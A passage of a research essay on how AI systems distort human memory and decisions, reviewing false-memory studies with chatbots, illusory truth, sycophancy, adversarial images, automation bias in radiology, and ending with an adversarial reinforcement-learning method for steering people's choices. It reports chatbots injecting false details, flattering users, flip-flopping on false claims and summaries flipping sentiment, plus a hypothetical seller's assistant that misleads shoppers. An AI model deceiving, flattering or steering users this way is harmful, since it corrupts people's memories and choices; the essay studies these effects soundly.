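When people remember an event, they piece together stored fragments and fill the gaps from their expectations and from what they have learned since. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus has studied since the 1970s how other people can supply the missing details. In 1974 she and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. Students guessed about 41 miles an hour when the question used the word "smashed" and about 32 when it used "contacted". In a follow-up, 32% of students who had read "smashed" remembered a week later seeing broken glass that was not in the film, compared with 14% of those who had read "hit".

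The misinformation effect occurs when misleading information received after an event distorts a person's memory of it. Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns (1978) showed people slides in which a red car hit a pedestrian at a road junction. They then asked whether another car had passed the red one while it waited at the stop sign or, in the misleading version, at the yield sign. Because the question was about the other car, few people examined what it assumed about the sign. When participants later picked the slide they had seen, 75% chose correctly after the accurate question and 41% after the misleading one.

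Psychologists disagree about what happens to the original memory. The suggestion may overwrite it, or people may keep both versions and lose track of which one they saw. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza (1985) suspected that many participants never noticed the original detail and accepted what the experimenter told them. They left the suggested item out of the final test, so that people chose between the true item and a new wrong one, and misled participants did almost as well as those who had not been misled. The witness gives the wrong answer under each explanation, so a manipulator has little reason to care which is right, but the explanation affects whether the truth can be recovered later.

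Suggestion can also produce false memories of whole events. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, 25% of participants falsely remembered getting lost in a shopping centre as children, and a larger replication found 35%. Alan Scoboria and colleagues pooled eight such studies with 423 people and found false memories in 30.4%. The rate rose to 46.1% when researchers included details from participants' own lives in the suggestion and asked them to imagine the event, without showing a photograph of it. A chatbot that stores earlier conversations has plenty of such personal details.

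### Chatbots, summaries and edited photographs

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether misleading suggestions from a machine could create false memories. Two hundred people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group took a memory test immediately. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading, on a written form or in a chat with an "AI police chatbot". One question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot. One version of the chatbot only asked the questions, while the other used a language model to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed the second version to agree with participants. When a participant accepted that the robbers had a car, it confirmed her answer, added invented details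 and praised her attention.

| What came before the memory test | False memories at once | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are the average share of the five false details that participants accepted, so 36.4% is not the share of people who were fooled. A week later, the false memories that the generative chatbot induced had not faded, but the gap with the control group had shrunk from 25.6 points to 16.4 because the control group's errors had nearly doubled. The first memory test may have caused this increase by mentioning the false details. People who had talked to the generative chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

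The agreement and praise probably increased false memories, rather than the use of a machine to ask the questions, because the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the online written form. Zaragoza and colleagues had found in 2001 that approving feedback from a human interviewer increases false memories too. Chan and colleagues did not include a human interviewer, so their results can't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than a flattering person. A chatbot that asks neutral questions can help, because recalling an event soon afterwards can strengthen the memory as long as nobody suggests new details. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had a chatbot take brief first accounts from mock witnesses, who then remembered more in later interviews with a person.

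*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that deliberately misinforms people. In the study, 180 people each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI summary of the article or discussed it with a language model, and in half of these cases the AI mixed false details with true ones. Participants then said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the article. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the misleading chatbot produced the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. The misleading summary had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

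According to *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, a blog post about the experiment, people who used the misleading chatbot formed false memories at 2.92 times the control group's rate. In an exchange quoted in the post, the chatbot passes on a false rumour as background and then asks an open question about privacy. As in the yield-sign question, the false detail is in a part of the sentence that people aren't asked to judge. But each condition had only 36 people, who had no personal stake in the article. They took the test straight after the chat, so the experiment doesn't show how long such memories last.

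AI-edited images can also give people false memories. For *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 200 people look at 24 photographs, do an unrelated task and then look at a second set. Some saw the same photographs again, while others saw versions that an AI tool had altered, for example by adding soldiers to a scene or removing signs of climate change. Altered photographs that AI had also turned into short videos had the largest effect. People who saw these videos reported 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group and were 1.19 times as confident in them. In that condition, 45.3% of the memories people reported about edited human figures were false. Flam (2025) points out in *AI Doesn't Just Lie* that participants knew they were looking at AI-generated material.

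These were memories of strangers' photographs seen a few minutes earlier, which are probably easier to change than memories of one's own life. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of research on faked media, cites work by Robert Nash and colleagues in which doctored photographs had a small but consistent effect on what people believed about past events.

Plain AI summaries can mislead people even when nobody intends it. Police increasingly use AI to write incident reports, as Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. The experiment closest to everyday use, *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), reused the accident involving Loftus's red car. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), 331 people watched an animated video of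 the accident and read a summary of it one or two days later. Their answers about the original scene were correct 83.6% of the time after an accurate summary and 44.8% of the time after a misleading one.

That gap of 39 points is close to the 34 points that Loftus, Miller and Burns found in 1978 without any AI. The result was also the same whether participants thought a person or a machine had written the summary. So AI text does not seem to distort memory more than human text does. But it does add many errors. When the researchers had ChatGPT and Gemini summarise such videos, the summaries left out an average of 51.6% of the central events, and 95% failed to mention that the car hit a pedestrian. However, the memory experiment tested wrong details, and an omission may do less harm to memory than a detail such as a wrong road sign.

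People also lose track of what they contributed. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports an experiment in which 184 people came up with ideas and wrote texts, some with AI support, and later misremembered which were their own. A user who mistakes an assistant's suggestion for her own idea has no reason to ask who benefits from it.

### Repetition and the feeling of truth

People tend to believe a statement a little more when they encounter it again, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment described in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had college students rate 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements recurring. The average rating of the recurring statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, and ratings rose for both true and false ones. *CogBias* (2026) cites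 a meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues that puts the average effect at *d* = 0.50.

The standard explanation for why repetition makes a claim seem true is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. A familiar sentence is easier to read, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) produced the same effect without repetition by showing people claims such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the legible claims true slightly more often. Relying on fluency is reasonable in ordinary life. There are many wrong answers to where Osorno is and only one right one, so the version a person keeps hearing is usually correct, but this no longer holds when one party decides what gets repeated.

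Knowing the facts only partly protects people from believing repeated falsehoods. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is the skirt Scotsmen wear. Plausibility limits the effect, though researchers dispute where the limit lies. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand (2018) found that seeing a fabricated headline once made it seem more accurate later, but that repetition did not increase belief that the Earth is a perfect square. Doris Lacassagne and colleagues later detected a small effect even for claims that absurd.

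Each repetition also adds less belief than the one before. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that belief rose most at the second encounter. A chatbot that mentioned a false claim twice in passing would therefore produce most of the increase in belief that weeks of repetition could, and would attract less suspicion.

It is less clear that the effect is about truth, because familiarity also makes people like things more (the mere exposure effect). *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* points out that most experiments never separate the two. Its own test used language models posing as social media users, so the question remains open for people. Either effect would be useful to an advertiser. There is still little direct evidence from people who hear a claim repeatedly from a chatbot, although a language model can easily reword a claim so that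 nobody would recognise the repetition.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and both said they had become surer of their views. William Hart and colleagues (2009) pooled 91 experiments on what people choose to read and found a moderate preference for information that agreed with their existing views (*d* = 0.36). The preference reversed when information that contradicted those views would help people reach a current goal.

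The more dramatic result, that balanced evidence pushes people's views further apart, has not held up as well. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2018) repeated the death penalty experiment with larger samples and other topics. People's views generally moved a little in the direction of the evidence, whatever they had believed before. So confirmation bias affects which evidence people see more than it prevents that evidence from changing their minds.

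A chatbot can strengthen this selection because the user writes the questions. Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao (2024) found that people researching a controversial topic asked more one-sided questions with conversational AI search than with ordinary web search. A system built to share the user's opinion made the imbalance worse.

Models also tend to agree with users even when this makes their answers less accurate, which is known as sycophancy. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven language models in which a user repeatedly insisted on the same false statement. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed it. If responses were independent, a user who tried ten times would get at least one affirmation 73% of the time from the worst model and less than 1% of the time from the best.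 Some models switched back and forth unpredictably, so a user who wants agreement may get it by repeating the claim.

Conversation can also correct beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that talking with an AI system made people believe less misinformation but did not lastingly improve their own ability to spot it.

### Images computed to fool machines

Neural networks that label photographs have an odd weakness. With small changes to many pixels, an attacker can make a network label a bear as a truck, while people still see a bear. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. To make one, they start from a photograph *X* and search for a similar image *X′* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

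−log *P*(wrong label | *X′*), with no pixel more than ε away from its value in *X*

*P* is the probability the network assigns to the wrong label, and ε is the largest permitted change in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255. The search is quick because the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects *P*. Nobody can do this for a human brain, but images that fool one network often fool others, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested them on people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

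They gave each of ten networks an added layer that blurred the picture much as the eye does, then computed images to fool all ten at once. They allowed changes large enough for people to notice (ε = 32). Each of 38 participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". As a control, they turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the amount of distortion but destroyed the effect on the networks.

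People made more mistakes with the adversarial pictures than with the controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures that matched neither of the available answers, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog". Participants chose the targeted animal more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see. With unlimited time, people generally identified the real object.

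Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller changes, with ε between 2 and 16, and let participants look at two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, the researchers might alter one version of a photograph of an omelette towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then ask which looked more like a cat. Across three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants chose the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With the smallest change they did so 52% of the time. A neural network that had not been used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time.

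Two extra choices in a hundred is far from control over what people see. Participants had to pick one of two nearly identical pictures with nothing else to guide them, and they could do so without mistaking the omelette for a cat. When people had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors even at ε = 16. Both teams speculate that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make him look more or less trustworthy, but neither tested this. Algorithms that learn from a person's earlier choices have steered people much further than altered pixels have.

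Researchers also dispute how much these effects reveal about human vision. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess how a machine would label a strange image. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that people were making educated guesses from features such as colour, and that their agreement with the machine's labels fell to near chance with better controls. This criticism applies less to Veerabadran's images, which lacked such obvious features but still produced the bias in all twelve conditions. The effect is probably real, but no one has demonstrated a use for it.

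### Contact, trust and life outside the laboratory

Only the illusory truth effect depends on repeated contact. Fazio and colleagues found it outside the laboratory in 2022, when they sent people trivia by text message over about two weeks. The misinformation effect needs just one contact, but the suggestion has to reach the person after the event and before she gives her account. An AI system that summarises meetings or incidents reaches people in that interval every time. Adversarial images need no earlier contact, but their effect on people has been shown only in the laboratory. The same is true of false memories induced by AI, since the experiments used videos, articles and photographs that meant little to the participants. However, the suggestive questioning that these experiments imitate has distorted testimony in real cases.

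None of these effects requires much trust in AI. In the red car experiment, people who distrusted AI were as easily misled as those who trusted it. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews said they relied more on the reviews, but the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants recognised.

Suspicion of a particular motive may protect people better than general doubts about machines. In a 1980 study, David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw attributed misleading details about a car accident to the driver's lawyer, and participants largely rejected them. A "written by AI" label doesn't show who would gain from an error.

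## How people lean on AI advice in decision support

Decision-support software gives advice and leaves the decision to a person. A radiologist reading a mammogram, for example, may see an AI system's suggested rating beside the image. She can ignore it, but it can influence her in several ways at once. The suggested rating is an anchor, and she may adjust too little from it. If the software labels a spot "suspicious" rather than "probably harmless", the wording frames what she looks for. She may defer to a displayed confidence of 94% as she would to a senior colleague, even if she doesn't know how the software calculated it. And if accepting the rating takes one click while rejecting it means typing a reason, agreement becomes the default.

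Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a radiologist to follow wrong advice, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls an error of commission, or to overlook something the machine did not flag, an error of omission. Both errors occur in mammography. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which incorrect computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had identified correctly without help.

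Small differences in effort affect how often people disagree with AI advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. People with a more favourable view of AI also corrected them less often.

An AI suggestion can also make doctors more confident without showing them anything new. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised assessments after seeing AI output. They changed ratings for various reasons, sometimes because the AI had pointed to a finding they had missed. But when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

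### When the suggestion is wrong

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on radiologists, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had made up but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

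Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures don't predict how many errors doctors make in practice. But they show that years of training protect people less than one might hope. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that experience protected readers better. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false markings, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. This may be because an expert can see at once that a marked blood vessel is normal, whereas choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS ratings is partly a matter of judgment.

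People defer more to AI when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The paper also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (probably measured in odds), while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. Good and bad advice both have large effects, so simply telling doctors to ignore AI would be a poor remedy.

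*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians using a recent language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers more reassuring evidence from ordinary clinical work. Its trial with real patients compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with the notes of those who had none. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's advice, but the comparison could easily miss a few wrong suggestions that doctors accepted.

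### Machine advice and human advice

In 2021, Susanne Gaube and colleagues tested whether doctors defer to machines in particular, as the term "automation bias" implies. They gave doctors advice that humans had written and labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) found similar results outside medicine. They showed 295 people 80 faces and asked whether each was a real person or a computer-generated image. Every face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI system or from people, and half the predictions were wrong. Participants in the AI group agreed with 30.5 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones. Those who thought the predictions came from people agreed with 30.2 and 16.7. The two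 groups did not differ significantly.

Participants seem to have relied on the AI predictions about equally whether they were right or wrong, although Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used them strategically, relying on them more when they were right. In an earlier study, people without guidance judged about 67% of such faces correctly. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the predictions would still agree with about 27 of the 40 correct ones and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. Compared with that baseline, the predictions added roughly four right answers and five wrong ones. Participants' overall accuracy was 66%, no better than without guidance.

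There is little evidence that people rely more on advice from machines than on advice from other people, at least when the advice is only a label. The practical difference is that one AI system can give the same wrong advice to thousands of people.

### Anchoring on a suggestion

In Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, anchoring appears as a distortion of Bayes' rule. For the radiologist, their model looks like this:

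odds of cancer = (evidence from the scan)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each piece of evidence is expressed as a ratio of how likely it would be if the patient had cancer to how likely it would be if she did not. If α, β and γ are all 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. In anchoring, the person gives the suggestion too much weight (β is above 1), and in confirmation bias they give their earlier belief too much weight (γ is above 1).

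Suppose the radiologist starts with even odds of cancer. The scan makes cancer a quarter as likely as no cancer, and the AI's record means its warning should double the odds. By Bayes' rule the odds are ¼ × 2 = ½, so she should judge that there is no cancer. If β is 3, the warning instead multiplies the odds by 2³ = 8, which brings them to 2. She then judges that there is cancer, even though she read the scan correctly.

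Rastogi and colleagues tested whether having more time makes people anchor less on AI predictions. They trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course from facts such as past failures and hours of study. Participants then saw an AI prediction for each of 36 students and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to make their own. For eight students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. With so few people, the result only just reached statistical significance.

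Some of this deference may have been sound reasoning from a false figure. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of the predictions in the test were correct. Someone who believed the 85% figure should have let a prediction multiply the odds of the predicted outcome by 5.7 (0.85/0.15), while the true rate justified multiplying them by only 1.4. But participants were given the same figure at every time limit, so it can't explain why extra seconds helped. A company that wants people to accept its advice could overstate the advice's accuracy, hurry them, or do both.

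Time pressure does not always have this effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, describes earlier findings as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

### Summaries that change the frame

People often read an AI summary instead of the original. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports an experiment by Abeer Alessa and colleagues in which 70 people read either reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or a language model's summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

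The university describes this as customers being "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative rise of 62%. The gap also comes from extreme cases, because the researchers picked summaries that had drastically changed the review's framing, for instance from negative to positive. Of all the summaries they examined, 26.5% changed the review's sentiment. If every one of those changes were as large and favourable as those in the test, and the other summaries had no effect, the average increase would be about 8 points. The true average is probably lower. The participants also weren't spending money.

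The experiment matters because nobody had asked the models to sell anything. Alessa's team tried 18 ways to correct such problems, and none worked for every model and situation. Most of the models they tested were small, and all are now old.

### Biases that outlast the advice

People can keep making an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, call this inheriting the bias. They asked people to play doctors and classify tissue images as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. Each of the first 60 images came with a label supposedly from an AI. The label was right for 50 images and wrong for all ten with one particular mix of cells, 60% of one colour and 40% of the other. The researchers then told participants that the AI was off and showed them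 25 more images.

Some participants received a warning beforehand. In the first experiment, it was a figure, worded as either "80% correct" or "20% wrong". In the other two, it was a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of errors on the kind of image the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
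| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: never had AI help | 4% | 6% |

The third experiment gives the clearest evidence of inherited bias. People who had used the AI without a warning later made four times as many of these errors as people who had never used it. When an image had equal numbers of dark and light cells, former users also tended to classify it as the AI would have.

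In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants with AI help said they had noticed errors, and they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. But people can estimate how often an adviser errs without knowing which of its answers are wrong. A seller could exploit this with an assistant that gave the phone shopper accurate answers about coverage, prices and contracts but always overstated how much data she needs. Its overall record would look good, and she might still choose plans that were too large after she stopped using it. Vicente and Matute tested people right after the AI was turned off, so their results don't show how long the habit lasts. They also cite a case study by Jethro Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians' own decisions shifted after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

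An AI can also amplify a bias it learns from people and pass it back to them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The right answer was "sad" half the time, but people chose it 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. When new participants saw the network's answers, their share of "sad" judgments rose from about 50% to 56%. Participants who saw other people's answers showed no such shift.

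The network exaggerated the bias because it was trained to match as many human answers as possible. When a set of faces gives little information, the best guess is always the more common answer, so a slight majority of "sad" answers in the data can lead the network to answer "sad" for nearly every unclear set. If developers then trained another network on the new participants' answers, it would start from a 56% majority instead of 53%. Glickman and Sharot did not train that second network, and accurate networks improved people's judgments in their experiments. But this feedback loop is realistic, because many AI systems learn from the behaviour of people who already use AI.

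### Rejecting good advice

People also sometimes rely too little on AI advice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) had participants bet money on forecasts by either a person or a statistical model. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including some errors, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and his colleagues called this algorithm aversion. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review by Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), confirms that people tend to hold past mistakes against an AI adviser more than against a human one.

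People can fail to benefit from good AI advice without making a visible mistake. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Physicians with access may have ignored its better answers or not known how to get them.

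Whether people rely on AI too much or too little depends largely on when they see its first error. Dratsch's team made the first ten suggestions correct. Vicente and Matute held back the images the AI would get wrong until after the tenth, because they did not want an early failure to destroy trust. Rastogi and colleagues overstated the AI's accuracy. Some of the strongest evidence for over-reliance therefore comes from experiments that first gave people reasons to trust the AI, and people who saw an error early would probably have deferred less. Real products don't guarantee an error-free start, but one that is right most of the time will usually make a good first impression, and its users will be least prepared for later errors.

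### Fluent and friendly advisers

Most of these experiments used bare labels or ratings, but chatbots explain themselves in good prose and a pleasant tone. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that this gets past the checks people normally apply to a source. He starts from epistemic vigilance, a theory by the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues that people constantly monitor what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, such as hesitation or self-interest. If they find none, they provisionally accept it.

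Among humans, fluency and helpfulness are informative because explaining a hard subject smoothly takes knowledge and helping patiently takes time. A language model produces both easily, whether or not its answer is right. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because the fluency is real but isn't evidence of understanding. He thinks they lower people's guard in four ways: fluent text feels true; a warm, competent manner suggests an expert who has something at stake; users may ask the machine to do the evaluating ("is this argument any good?"); and training for approval makes models agreeable. In his view this differs from automation bias because people not only fail to check the machine but also give it a kind of trust that developed for humans. He acknowledges that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly.

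The best support comes from Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, in which 477 adults interacted with an assistant that gave false information. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, adds that the assistant was called Aida and gave health advice, and that everyone saw the same scripted conversation. In the chatty version, Aida made small talk, recalled earlier details and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if typing. People trusted this version more. They did not think it was more accurate or objective, but they were less inclined to see it as cold and mechanical. This fits Maynard's idea that being vigilant means looking for reasons to doubt, since the chatty style removed a reason to doubt Aida without adding a reason to believe it. The experiment did not measure whether anyone would have acted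 on the advice.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Half the participants got a warm version that used emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". These participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues stress this result, but the estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance. Warmth probably makes people agree more in general, and it did not detectably reduce how many questions they answered correctly.

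Other results count against Maynard. In the same study, 82 people looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. How much a person already trusted chatbots had the most influence on whether they checked, while the chatbot's warmth and the correctness of its answer made no detectable difference. The setting encouraged checking, with a search button beside the chatbot and a small payment for each question, but it's hard to argue that the chatbot had disarmed people who checked everything. And the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment deferred to a bare category that had neither fluency nor warmth.

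Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and trust their ability to spot problems. Yazan's data on this are mixed. People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, but those who felt familiar with the topic did worse. On present evidence, people defer to AI even without a friendly manner, which adds only modestly to their trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the idea that fluent language worsens automation bias in medicine as plausible but untested.

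### Remedies and their costs

One remedy for over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the advice, so that it doesn't anchor their first judgment. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think when they would otherwise just accept the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several such designs with 199 people, including one that made them wait for the advice and one that made them ask for it. The designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. A radiologist who decides first also has to read the whole scan herself, so the AI saves her little or no time.

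Explanations are more popular but less reliable. If the software gives a reason for flagging a possible cancer, the radiologist can in theory spot a bad one. In practice, a reason often makes advice more convincing whether or not the advice is right. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the advice easier than doing the task alone. A line drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A paragraph about tissue density does not help a radiologist who would have to re-examine the whole image to verify it. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

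Warnings are easy to add, and the table of tissue experiments shows that they can help, though not consistently. The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant. Their warnings did not make people reject correct advice, perhaps because the task was so easy that people could see when the AI was right. Warnings may do more harm on harder tasks. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which people became less likely to trust a fair model when it came with a warning about bias.

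A fact-checking button helps only the people who use it. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, people who verified the false claims found them much less credible. But when verification was optional, only 61 of 122 people chose to do it, according to Век, and a button that did not work made almost no difference to trust.

In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, extra time alone did little to help people overcome wrong AI suggestions. They gave 479 people the same student-prediction task but withheld from the AI some facts that the people had. One group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people working without it were right 61.8% of the time, while people who saw its prediction and had a constant 18 seconds were right 36.4% of the time. Extra time alone raised this to only 37.5%. Adding a note that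 the AI's confidence was low raised it to 43.8%, which recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost when people saw the wrong suggestion.

Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including people who worked alone. People who got extra time but no explanation also accepted fewer of the AI's confident predictions (84%) than the other groups that got no explanation (about 88%). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending longer on the AI's weakest predictions made the AI look worse than it was.

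Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose there are two possible answers and the AI is right a fraction *p* of the time. A remedy reduces acceptance of wrong advice by *a* points and acceptance of right advice by *b* points. Accuracy then changes by:

(1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*

The more accurate an AI is, the more precisely a safeguard has to target its errors. For example, a safeguard might reduce how often people agree with wrong advice by 20 percentage points, but also reduce how often they agree with right advice by 3 points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would fall by 0.7 points, because they would gain 2 points from rejecting wrong advice and lose 2.7 from rejecting right advice. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the same safeguard would raise their accuracy by 6.2 points.

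The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. If missing a cancer is ten times as harmful as calling a healthy woman back for another test, a remedy that prevents misses can be worthwhile even if it lowers overall accuracy. A hospital might require radiologists to decide first only when the AI suggests that a scan is clear, and accept the extra reading time for those scans.

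## Algorithms that learn to steer an individual's choices

In most of the experiments on AI advice, researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. An algorithm can instead use people's behaviour to learn when a reward or a piece of bad advice will influence them most. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) sets out a general method for this and tests it in three simple games. The algorithm learned people's weaknesses from records of how they had played, without being given a list of known biases. Dezfouli and colleagues regard these weaknesses as implicit generalisations of the traditional biases.

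### Practising on simulated people

Dezfouli and colleagues call the steering algorithm the adversary. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives a score for each and gradually shifts towards those that score well. This takes hundreds of thousands of training steps, far too many for human players to complete, so the adversary practises on a simulated player.

The simulated player is a learner model, a neural network that predicts a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. It keeps an internal state, a running summary of the game so far, and updates this after every trial. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on records of people playing an ordinary version of each game, with nobody steering them. The training makes this quantity as small as possible:

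*L*(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ)

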